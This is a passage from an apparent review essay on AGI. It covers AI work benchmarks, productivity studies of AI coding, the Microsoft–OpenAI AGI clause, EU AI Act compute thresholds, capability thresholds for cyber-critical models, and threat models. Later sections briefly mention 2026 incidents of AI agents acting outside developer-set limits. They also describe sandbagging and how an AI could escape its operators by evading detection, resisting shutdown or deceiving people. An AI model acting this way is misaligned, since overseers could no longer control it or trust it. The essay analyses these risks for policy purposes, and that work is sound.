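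Patwardhan and colleagues got a much more favourable result with different tasks. Professionals from 44 mostly digital occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. They judged the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to have done as well as the human or better 47.6% of the time.

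Both papers appeared in October 2025, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% mostly reflects differences between the tests rather than AI progress. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models all the relevant information at the start, and many of their tasks called for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Mazeika and colleagues asked for whole projects, often with 3D models or video. A claim that AI "matches professionals" can therefore be true of one sample of office work and far from true of another.

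Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that score higher on both tests to be more useful, but say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a profession from start to finish. An accountant, for instance, also has to find out what the client forgot to mention.

In a more realistic test, Epoch AI, which published this review, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This is the share of requirements they met, not the share of jobs they could do, and an employee would still have to find and fix what a model got wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)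 later tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee.

### Evidence of adoption and spending

Adoption shows that people use AI, not that it can do their jobs or make them more productive. A firm can buy a licence for every employee and gain nothing, or gain a lot from a system that would fail most of the tests above, if that system suits its work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that put AI adoption among software developers at 90% in 2025, and reports that over 70% of developers said they used AI daily in 2026. At the software company studied in the paper, the share of code changes that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

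Spending shows how much customers will pay, but it can grow much faster than the work they get in return. The same company's monthly spending per developer on the AI tool Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of code changes each developer submitted rose only about 1.7-fold.

Spending can also understate the benefit. A lawyer who pays $100 a month for a tool that saves ten hours gains far more than $100.

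Using AI doesn't always reduce demand for human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published in November 2026 with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit from this message. The finding also doesn't show that AI caused the larger budgets, since clients with complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills.

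### Evidence of effects on output

Software development provides the most detailed evidence about output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. One study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main program.

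Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of the increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's pull requests after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised pull requests to 1.46 times what they would otherwise have been. Most of the gain came gradually as developers used the tools more, not when they first adopted them.

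The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, estimated gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

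Reviewers struggled to keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers didn't withdraw a larger share of merged changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but subtle defects could take longer to appear.

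The effect also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in projects started since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if existing systems slow the spread of a new technology.

He and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra code was worth anything to customers. Demirer and colleagues come closer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The gains shrink at each stage of production:

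| Stage | Amount after adopting all the AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

AI's effect on programming looks transformative when measured in lines of code, but more like a useful improvement when measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, since people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the estimate for releases excludes the most autonomous tools, which can't release software themselves. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because one release can contain much more than another.

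The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find good ones. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so they could miss savings there.

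## Deciding which rules and risk assessments should depend on AGI

Economists can measure how AI affects output without deciding whether it is general. People who write contracts, laws and safety policies have a harder job because they must decide in advance which facts will matter. A rule needs a *trigger*, the condition that brings it into force. The trigger could be the arrival of AGI, a measured capability, the amount of computation used in training, or an observed effect such as job losses.

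Suppose a water company plans to cut off remote access to its pumps once AI makes attacks on them much easier. If it waits for AGI, it may act years too late, because a system could be very good at breaking into pumps and bad at most other things. It could instead wait for a successful attack on another water company, but by then that company's customers would already have lost their water. A better trigger would be an AI model breaking into a replica of the company's own control system.

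| Trigger | Clarity | Ease of manipulation | Fit to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Poor, unless the rule adopts one definition and a test for it | Easy for whoever makes the declaration | Loose, because some dangers don't need generality |
| Measured capability | Good, if the rule names the test, the harness and the pass mark | Possible, for example by testing half-heartedly | Close, if the test resembles the danger |
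| Training compute | Very good, and developers can calculate it before training starts | Possible, by stopping just below the limit | Loose, because the same compute buys more ability every year |
| Observed effect | Good for the effect, poor for whether AI caused it | Large harms are hard to hide, but their cause is easy to dispute | Exact, but late |

Waiting for harm before acting would be reckless with engineered diseases, but it is less of a problem when money can repair the harm. For example, a government could start paying for retraining whenever unemployment in an occupation rises by five percentage points, without having to show that AI was responsible.

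### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

The best-known AGI trigger was in the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, but it refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". A large collection of specialised services, like the one Drexler describes, might therefore satisfy the charter's definition but not the contract's.

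VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms with OpenAI covered only technology from before AGI, and that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. The six included Brockman, who later said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and Toner, who later called the term a "fuzzy cloud".

This arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, and the definition was too vague to show that either was wrong. Bostrom told TRT World that, in practice, AGI might mean whatever level of intelligence OpenAI chose as the point where its obligations to Microsoft ended. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and was said to be worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

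OpenAI did have a safeguard. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer VentureBeat interviewed, pointed out that the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and that most held no shares in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to letting a board decide but thought the conflict between Microsoft's interests and the nonprofit's could end in a "big dispute". Independent directors may well be more honest than shareholders, but they would still need a way to count economically valuable work.

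OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a profit threshold for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about a 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this threshold as an addition to the old definition, not a replacement.

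A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but this one still left room for argument because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the money. If a model earned $10 billion a year, OpenAI could say that it would reach $100 billion within ten years, and Microsoft could reply that a competitor would replace it in two. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a price war could wipe out the profits of a brilliant system. Calling the threshold "AGI" was misleading. It makes more sense as a commercial term, a reasonable way to ensure that early investors got their money before Microsoft's licence ended.

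In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new agreement also made much less depend on the verdict:

| Term | What would end it under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | The year 2032, with models built after AGI included |
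| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | The panel verifying AGI, or the year 2030 if that came first |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | The panel verifying AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud | AGI |

Independent experts on a panel have less reason to favour either company, but they would still have needed to agree on which work counts and how to measure it. The announcement gave no test. It did include one different trigger, under which limits on training compute would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration. The companies chose something engineers can calculate for a restriction that engineers had to obey while designing a model.

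The clause no longer appears to be in force. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from that phrase that the clause has been removed. The Decoder reports the same, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and any duty to announce AGI have been removed too. The inference is probably right, although the announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which AGI could previously have ended.

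Brockman's statement in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI therefore seems to have had no effect on what Microsoft was owed. A year earlier, the same statement from OpenAI's board could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. The companies replaced a question that nobody could settle with dates and a cap that both can plan around.

Courts can also avoid the question. Musk's case concerned whether OpenAI, whose mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, had broken its charitable promises. The Information reports that the judge barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, on the grounds that the trial was about a breach of trust, not safety.

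### Generality and compute in the EU AI Act

The computer scientist Pei Wang rightly told TRT World that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. But a law needs only one definition, and lawmakers can choose a term with less history. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

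This standard is far below AGI. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. GPT-3 used about three times that much in 2020, and hardly anyone thinks it was AGI. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

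The Act adds heavier duties for models with *systemic risk*, including testing for dangerous behaviour, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training used more than

$$10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

GPT-4's training used roughly twice that much and Grok 4's about 50 times as much. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. Regulators can therefore use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine before any testing.

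A fixed FLOP threshold becomes a worse filter over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then in three years a developer could match today's $10^{25}$ FLOP model with only $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers some of its abilities with little compute. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

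The generality requirement also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the genetic sequences of viruses, and the model turns out to be good at making them more infectious. It can't write a letter or add two numbers, so it might not count as a general-purpose model. The Act has separate rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices, but the duty to test for systemic risk would not apply if the model isn't general-purpose, even though it might be more dangerous than most chatbots.

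### Capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

AI companies' own safety policies depend more directly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for the specific dangerous capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Decoder lists the tracked areas as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Autonomous replication and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, are in a separate group because OpenAI doesn't yet know how to assess them well.

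Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works in a similar way. In May 2025 the company hadn't shown that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it applied stricter safeguards to the model because it couldn't rule that out. Acting on a risk that tests can't exclude puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an AGI clause usually has no effect until somebody declares that AGI exists.

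OpenAI followed the same course with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. After more tests, it designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing it at every stage.

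OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful use, so OpenAI can release a model rated Critical under certain conditions. On the day of the release, OpenAI's president, Brockman, left it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI could still apply its cybersecurity threshold, which is good evidence that people can act on a hazard without settling whether a system is general.

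The rating is limited evidence because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, and because an alarming rating can also advertise a powerful product. But a company that only wanted publicity could have chosen something less disruptive to its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

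Capability thresholds can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High level in cybersecurity depends on AI *automating* attacks, although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. The critique also describes the Critical level as extremely high, yet an OpenAI model reached it less than 18 months after the company published the framework. Measurement is also a problem, because if a rule set the pass mark on ARC-AGI-3 at 80%, Astra would pass or fail depending on the harness.

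A company that sets its own threshold can move it. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework in August. There are legitimate reasons to rewrite it, since Critical is the top of the scale and the scale is not much use once all new models reach it. But the same company shouldn't be the only one to decide both where the threshold is and whether its product has crossed it. A law could stop companies from moving the threshold, but it would be slower to correct if the threshold turned out to be in the wrong place.

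### Whether the impossibility of AGI would make AI safe

Some people think these precautions are unnecessary because AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith gave their book the subtitle *AI without fear*, and in *Why machines will still not rule the world* they dismiss as hyperbole the idea that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction. They imply the following argument without setting it out in full:

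1. The catastrophe that people fear is hyperintelligent AI deciding to "switch off" mankind.
2. To do this, a machine would need general intelligence, because it would have to cope with an open and constantly changing world.
3. Machines can't have general intelligence, because mathematics can't adequately model the complex systems that produce it.
4. So the fear is unfounded.

The third step is the impossibility claim examined earlier, which has serious problems. Even if it were correct, the argument would rule out only the catastrophe in the first step. The broader conclusion that AI can't cause *any* catastrophe also requires the premise that only a generally intelligent machine could cause one. Landgrebe and Smith don't defend that premise, and some of what they say counts against it.

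They concede, for example, that language models are very effective in software engineering under careful review. Their argument is also least reassuring about targets like computer systems. They distinguish complex systems from *logic systems*, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and a program is much closer to a logic system than a brain is. An attacker can also run a copy of the program thousands of times and see at once what worked. Finding a flaw in the code therefore needn't be hard, although some parts of an attack still would be, because the people who operate a network are complex systems.

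Landgrebe and Smith's view also supports a different fear, that people will rely on AI for work it can't do reliably. They say that AI-generated code takes too little account of the system around it and "all too often" causes outages, citing outages at Amazon in March 2026. If machines can never cope reliably with new situations, putting them in charge of a power grid is dangerous, and more dangerous if their fluent answers persuade people to trust them. An engineer who believes Landgrebe and Smith should want strict limits on where AI is used.

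Other arguments that AGI is infeasible also fail to rule out dangerous AI that falls short of it. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, but an AI that can't do physical work could still help someone attack a hospital's computers. Even if the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues applied to human behaviour as a whole, it would not limit how well a system could learn to find software flaws.

### Which dangers need generality

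A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm and how. Threat models differ in how much the AI has to do by itself, because people can supply whatever abilities it lacks.

| Danger | What the AI has to do | What people could supply | Would proof that AGI is impossible remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on essential services | Find and exploit flaws in software | The target, the motive and the money | No |
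| Biological or chemical weapons | Solve technical problems that would stop an amateur | Materials and laboratory work | No |
| Accidents from misplaced trust | Fail while controlling something important | The decision to rely on it | No, and it might make accidents more likely |
| AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it | Do most of the work of a research laboratory | Computers and approval | Only if the proof covered that work |
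| Permanent loss of control to AI | Outperform people widely, resist their countermeasures and keep itself running | Less and less over time | Largely, if the proof covered abilities it couldn't do without |

Loss of control is the risk that requires the most general abilities. To escape its operators permanently, a system would have to obtain computers and money, avoid detection, and respond when governments and companies tried to shut it down. Eventually it would also need electricity, replacement chips, and people or robots to install them, which is why Toner suggests treating AI's ability to maintain its own energy and chip supply as a separate milestone. A proof that machines could never do this work would be reassuring, although a system might still pay people to do it or deceive them into doing it.

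Temporary loss of control requires much less than a permanent takeover. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites one of these incidents, along with Astra's abilities, as a reason for stronger safeguards. The incidents don't show that a permanent takeover is close, but the agents could do damage whether or not anyone agreed that they were AGI.

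### Why generality still matters

There is a good case that an AI system with only specialised skills is less dangerous than it sounds. A serious cyber attack usually has many stages. The attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, understand an unfamiliar network, avoid being noticed, work out which machines matter and perhaps fool an employee on the phone. A system that can do only the technical stages would get stuck at the others.

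Suppose an attack has eight stages and needs all of them. A system succeeds 99% of the time at the two technical stages and 50% of the time at each of the rest. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing the attack is

$$0.99^2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 1.5\%.$$

Raising the six weaker abilities to 90% increases this to

$$0.99^2 \times 0.9^6 \approx 52\%.$$

The system has become 34 times more likely to succeed without getting any better at hacking. Broad competence lets it plan the whole attack, adapt when a stage fails and combine skills that would otherwise take several people. It also makes the system useful to more attackers, because someone with no training can describe what they want in ordinary language.

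Astra is consistent with both this view and the opposite one. It attempts nearly any written task, so its Critical rating doesn't show that a narrow system could have earned the same one. General training may be part of the reason it is so good at finding flaws.

The calculation doesn't show that specialist systems are safe. A human attacker could handle the six stages where the AI is weaker and leave the technical ones to it. An automated system with a 1.5% chance of success per target could also attack 1,000 similar targets and break into about 15 on average, unless the defenders learned from the early attempts. Generality makes many dangers worse, but a rule that applied only to general systems would miss cases in which human help or repeated attempts make up for a lack of generality.

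Generality should also affect how widely a developer tests. The developers of a chess program don't need to check whether it can design a virus, but the developers of a model that can attempt any task have to check for many hazards, including some that nobody has listed yet. This is a good reason for the EU to base duties to document and test a model on its generality. Stricter measures, such as withholding a model or limiting who can use it, should depend on the test results, since a narrow model that designs viruses might need them more than a chatbot does.
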